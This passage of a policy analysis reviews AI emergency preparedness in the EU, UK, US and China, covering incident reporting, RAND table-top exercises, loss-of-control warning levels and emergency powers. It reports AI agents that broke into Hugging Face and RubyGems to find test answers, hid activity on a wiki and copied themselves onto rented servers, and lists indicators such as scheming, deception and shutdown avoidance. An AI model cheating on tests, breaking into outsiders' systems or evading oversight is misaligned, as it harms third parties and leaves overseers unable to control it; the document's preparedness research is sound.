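Reporting worked reasonably well for the two cases the companies recognised as serious. The Commission received private briefings before the public announcements, and Anthropic's search shows that developers sometimes look for their own failures. Enforcement was days away, and that threat may have helped.

Authorities relied on the victims, the companies and outside researchers to detect incidents. No authority appears to have discovered any of the first four cases in the table. This is partly unavoidable, because the AI Office can't monitor every company's tests or every website. But the researchers who found the wiki and RubyGems cases used traces that the agents had left on public sites. An institute with a few skilled analysts could also look for such traces and ask developers to make their agents easier to identify.

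Authorities were weaker at handling the information afterwards. The Commission learned about some incidents from newspapers, and in November it was still asking how many there had been. On 16 November, the AI Office included incidents in an overview for the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. It does not seem to have publicly warned other organisations that could be targets of agents.

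The incidents did not test the emergency powers. In July the Commission had neither the power nor a reason to order a model off the market, and the Hugging Face attack became public only after the damage was done. If the agents had shut down a waterworks instead, notice within 12 days would have come too late to help.

### Whether anyone had predicted it

Officials had anticipated the general danger. The European Commission had listed loss of control and cyber offence as systemic risks and had contractors covering both, and the British institute was recruiting people to improve its risk models for agents.

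Politicians were focused on human attackers. When Virkkunen presented the EU's Action Plan on cybersecurity and AI in July, she warned that AI could produce a tool for exploiting a software flaw in minutes or hours, when such a tool might otherwise cost over €1 million on the grey market. She was concerned that somebody would use such tools against Europe's infrastructure. The Commission published the plan on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no human attacker, began two days later.

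A threat model that starts with human attackers and their motives can easily miss this kind of event. The agents went to such trouble for the answers to an AI test because the answers would help them finish their task. No criminal gang would have done the same. To foresee it, the analysts would have had to start from an agent's goal and ask where on the internet the agent could find a shortcut.

The institutes and the AI Office had most of the evidence they needed to foresee that a model might one day hack an outsider in order to cheat. METR had reported a few months earlier that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, according to Arnold and Llerena. The British institute had measured how quickly models' hacking skills were improving, and developers were known to switch off safeguards for some tests. Neither institute nor any of the AI Office's contractors seems to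 have published a threat model combining these facts before July, though the British institute may have produced one privately.

Such a threat model would also have pointed to different potential victims. Ransomware analysts look for companies that can pay, and sabotage analysts look at power stations and waterworks. An agent trying to finish its task may go wherever there are test answers, useful software, data or a place to leave messages. Hugging Face, RubyGems and a little-known wiki all fit that description, and none would have been high on a national list of critical infrastructure.

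## What exercises and studies show about planning from threat models

RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, has tested what senior officials do when given a threat model during a simulated crisis. It developed three exercises with the British institute (UK AISI) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and ran them with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The threat model was a story about criminals who used an AI model for cyberattacks, and the officials had to decide what a government should do.

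### The European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that each had 15 to 20 officials playing members of the Cabinet in a story with two turns.

In the first turn, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale attacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. This gave ministers some influence over the company, but acting against it meant admitting a mistake and harming a business they had treated as a national asset.

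In the second turn, a competitor released an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. The criminals could now switch to it, so FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the attack, whatever the government had persuaded it to do. Defences at the target, such as repaired software and offline backups, would still work.

Nobody had agreed in advance when AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The right threshold isn't obvious, because a rule about single events, such as fifty thousand homes losing water, would not cover a month in which criminals locked the computers of ten small companies every day. Planners would also need a rule about totals, such as calling a meeting of ministers when ransomware reports reach twice the usual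 number in a week.

The officials also had no independent way to judge what FlowGPT could do and relied on its developer's own risk assessments, which might be biased. National agencies didn't know how exposed their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide which systems to protect first.

International cooperation was too slow to help during the crisis. The officials discussed whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. On public communication, they preferred to give the organisations most at risk specific, practical information rather than issue a broad warning or stay silent.

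### What three role-plays can show

Between 45 and 60 senior officials took part, but they formed only three groups. All three groups faced the same scenario, so they may have reached similar conclusions because of how RAND wrote it. The finding that they lacked an independent way to judge FlowGPT seems to come partly from the scenario. The UK AISI helped design the exercises and had an interest in that finding, because it exists to provide independent evaluation.

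The finding about thresholds is more convincing. The scenario left the senior officials to decide when the attacks had become a crisis, and any who knew of an agreed national threshold would probably have mentioned it. A threshold may still have existed in some ministry's plan that nobody in the room had read, but for an emergency planner that would be almost as bad as having none.

Real events support the finding about developers. After the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission depended on what OpenAI chose to report and was still asking for details in November.

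A role-play can't show what ministers would do with their careers and an election at stake. RAND's exercises also can't show whether an agreed threshold would lead to better decisions, because no group had one. RAND could run a new series in which half the groups have a threshold and compare how long each group takes to act, though a group that acts sooner might still make the wrong decision.

### The American exercises

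RAND ran an exercise with a different scenario four times in the United States over two months, starting in spring 2025. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that participants played the senior national security officials who advise the president. Each exercise took two hours and required no preparation.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

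The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter any move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a runaway agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily prepare to fight China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second.

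In the European scenario, by contrast, everyone knew that criminals were using FlowGPT, so the officials argued about when to act and whom to believe. Exercises tend to expose whatever problem their designers leave unresolved, so two exercises will both miss a problem that neither includes. Neither of these scenarios included a developer that didn't know its own agents had escaped, which happened several times in 2026.

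The American participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted a plan for identifying and shutting down infected machines, but didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could organise a shutdown. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, so officials would need another way to talk to each other.

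They disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, because some feared that people would smash equipment that responders needed.

These results reflect researchers' views more than officials'. Of the 50 participants in the four exercises, 33 were analysts at RAND or other research organisations and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the fourth exercise. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with changes, such as giving participants a way to identify the attacker quickly. This would be a better test of whether that ability is worth funding than asking people whether they want it.

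### When an incident becomes an emergency

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already concluded in July 2025, using a different method, that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Two of the researchers, Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria, later worked on the European exercises, so the two findings on thresholds are not fully independent.

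A late decision could be harmful because, as Somani and colleagues warn, containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, regular training exercises at AI companies, and protection for employees who report problems. They also want the AI security institutes, developers and government departments to coordinate better across borders.

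The lack of a shared definition of loss of control makes thresholds harder to agree on. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some definitions concern the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that people have no clear path to regaining control. An agent that ignores its operator for ten minutes might count under the first kind of definition, but would not count under the second if the operator could still switch it off. Apollo's own scale has three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

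The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list *indicators*, types of behaviour that could signal danger, and then look for *indications*, documented cases of them. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulating, deceiving, avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradually drifting from intended behaviour.

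The institute, an American think tank, then defines five warning levels above a normal level of zero. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What people have observed | Example: AI agents that run water pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators | The agents follow instructions in tests and at work |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | In a laboratory, an agent hides an error to avoid being switched off |
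| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator | One waterworks finds that its agent gave itself extra permissions |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern | Agents at waterworks in three countries do the same |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm | Agents at many waterworks falsify pressure reports, and homes lose water |
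| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and the harm is large | Nobody can switch the agents off |

The levels would give officials in different countries a common language. They would also help with slow changes, since the level would rise if a second and third waterworks had the same problem, even if nobody had been hurt.

These levels fit the 2026 incidents poorly, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into a real company's computers, and measurable harm belongs to level 4. It is also unclear whether level 4 requires all four of its conditions or just one. If concealment alone is enough, the agents on the German wiki reached level 4 by hiding some of their activity, although they did little damage.

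A warning level also differs from an escalation threshold, because it describes the danger but doesn't specify who has to act. A government could turn level 3 into a threshold by requiring the cyber agency, once that level is reached, to call the developers within an hour and brief a minister the same day. Officials would also need training to use the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology found in two exercises of its own that policymakers knew much less than researchers about what a loss of control could involve.

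A threshold for international action may have to be lower than a national one. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that escalation has to happen early enough for other countries to help contain the harm. If Belgium waited until it was certain that an AI agent had attacked its waterworks, the Dutch might learn of the danger only when their own pumps stopped. But if countries reported every suspicion, they might stop reading each other's warnings. A sensible compromise would be a low threshold for telling other countries and a higher one for asking them to act.

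### The case against planning from a few threat models

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object to how governments usually plan. Officials typically rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. This works only if they can predict which crisis will come. AI crises are hard to predict because experts' timelines differ widely, new abilities can appear suddenly, and systems fail in unexpected ways.

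The main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not cover a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. The two-year limit alone could exclude some of the most serious AI risks.

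Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare *capabilities* that would be useful in many crises. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that customers are already using. Their method has three steps.

First, planners collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they vary three features within each class. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI model, and whether the model acts without human approval. Each feature has two options, which gives eight combinations, so a planner thinking only of criminal gangs would also have to consider accidents.

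Second, they rate each capability against each scenario by asking five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
- How much harm would using it do to others?

Third, they choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability gets a point for each scenario where it is needed, helps at least partly and doesn't do severe harm. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to attack a waterworks. Having a lead agency ready would earn a point, because it helps and harms nobody. Switching the chatbot off nationwide might stop the gang, but hospitals could lose a system they rely on. If planners rated that harm as severe, the shutdown would get no point.

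### What the pilot found

The team identified 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them, each at most twice. A full exercise with 28 scenarios would require rating 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, preferably with several experts rating each pair. The researchers did the rating themselves and regard the results as an illustration.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32%, the highest share. A government that followed only the no-regret rule could therefore be well prepared to coordinate its institutions but have no way to stop the model.

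The team judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control but 36% for cyberattacks, probably because governments already have cyber response teams. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a country with most of them could still fail.

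A law can require a developer to report a runaway agent within 24 hours, but the report won't help much if the agency that receives it can't identify the agent's copies or get anyone to stop them.

### Why planners still need threat models

One objection to Mengesha and colleagues is that nobody can choose useful capabilities without imagining what they are for. Their own method begins with a collection of scenarios drawn from published work on AI threats. A government that had never considered an agent searching for test answers would have had little reason to warn the people who run a software library about it.

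Existing practice supports this reply. In the 2000s, the United States derived its national list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios. China's national standard for writing emergency plans, GB/T 46791, took effect in July 2026. It also has planners start with scenarios, then work out the tasks they create and the capabilities those tasks need.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios on the American list involved terrorism, which shows the danger of a narrow selection. The influenza example also supports using more threat models, because Britain would have been better prepared if its planners had studied several diseases that spread in different ways. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many threat models to use and how far to trust their probabilities.

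Ignoring probabilities can also rank capabilities in the wrong order. Suppose one capability would help in three scenarios that each have a 1% chance of happening this year, and another would help in a single scenario with a 20% chance. The first gets three points and the second gets one, although the government is much more likely to need the second. Mengesha and colleagues accept that treating every scenario equally is a choice, and that the selection of scenarios then implicitly weights the results. They reply that adding probabilities would bring back the guesses they wanted to avoid.

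That answer is stronger for runaway agents than for ransomware, where planners have years of police records they should use. For an agent that copies itself across rented servers, a planner can learn more by asking who would notice the copies and who could have them deleted.

Some measures look useful under either approach. Both the American and European exercises pointed to technical expertise inside government and better protection for infrastructure. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, a set of policy options for Europe that should work in different futures, includes hiring AI experts at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure. It also includes a unified European capital market, which would do little to help during an attack on a waterworks. Planners should be wary of a measure that seems to suit every future, because it may have little to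 do with any particular emergency.

### Emergency powers in British law

Many of the capabilities would require legal powers. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Its paper *Preparing for AI Emergencies* called the existing safeguards, which depend heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile", according to a law firm summary by Gevao.

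The think tank wanted a future AI law to give ministers emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. If a gang used a chatbot to attack a waterworks, for example, ministers could first demand to know which accounts the gang was using, then order the developer to close them, and only as a last resort block the chatbot in Britain. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular exercises with the government.

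The government has addressed mainly the last of these powers. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), it rejected Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown power in September 2026, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported the related concern that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

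These are good reasons not to depend on a national shutdown, but they don't weaken the case for the other two powers. Ministers could use information about the gang's accounts even if the same model remained available in France. The AI clause that the government added to its cyber bill in October would partly provide the first power by helping officials learn from incidents. It would not clearly let a minister tell a developer what to do during an attack.

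Britain also has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Mason, in *When war comes home*, pointed out that nobody has ever used its emergency powers. Ministers would be taking a risk if they first used them on an American AI company during an attack, when the company's lawyers might object. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on its coming review of the act, and could use the review to say whether those powers would cover an AI developer.

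TIME's newsletter suggested that the think tank's plan could appeal to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies. Because companies can most easily ignore orders from these countries, their governments would need some other form of pressure, such as government contracts or market access.

On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four principles, including that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong and that developers should report incidents quickly. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on them during Britain's presidency next year. The principles don't give British ministers any new powers for an emergency before then.

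### AI in China's national emergency plan

China's general emergency plan, the National Emergency Response Plan, has included AI since February 2025. It mentions "artificial intelligence security" only once, in a list of things officials should monitor, which is a smaller role than some descriptions suggest. (The Chinese word for security also means safety.) The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, plant pests, food safety and unusual movements in financial markets.

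The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order, and doesn't name AI in any of these categories. The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents, which the plan counts as accidents, so that office would probably lead if an AI agent attacked a waterworks. If somebody used AI to make a virus, the National Health Commission would handle the outbreak. Neither this plan nor the European ones specifies who would lead if an agent rented servers and copied itself without breaking into anything.

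Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the mention of AI as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. This is weak evidence, because AI is only one entry in a list that also includes plant pests. Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI is stronger evidence.

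The Chinese plan's general rules may matter more than its mention of AI. It has four warning levels and four response levels, with level one the most serious. Level one is the mildest warning on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, so officials in an international emergency would need to say which scale they meant. Chinese departments set the detailed criteria in separate plans, so an AI threshold would have to appear in one of those plans.

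Local authorities must immediately report any event that could develop into a major emergency, whatever its current level. They must also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely, dangerous and out of the ordinary. A runaway agent could qualify under both rules before it had hurt anyone, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. But the rules don't include guidance on recognising such an agent, and local officials may worry about the consequences of raising a false alarm.

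TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued more specific guidance in September 2025. The guidance sorts generative AI security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules still focus mainly on content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

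A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, already works this way. When a model reaches a "yellow line", the company should add stronger protection and more oversight. At a "red line", it can halt the model's development or release. A government still has to decide when to take over, because the framework covers only the company's actions.

The national plan also requires the departments that write emergency plans to rehearse them regularly. If they rehearsed a scenario in which an AI agent had copied itself onto rented servers, they would learn within an hour or two whether the cyberspace office, the police and the industry ministry each expected one of the others to lead.
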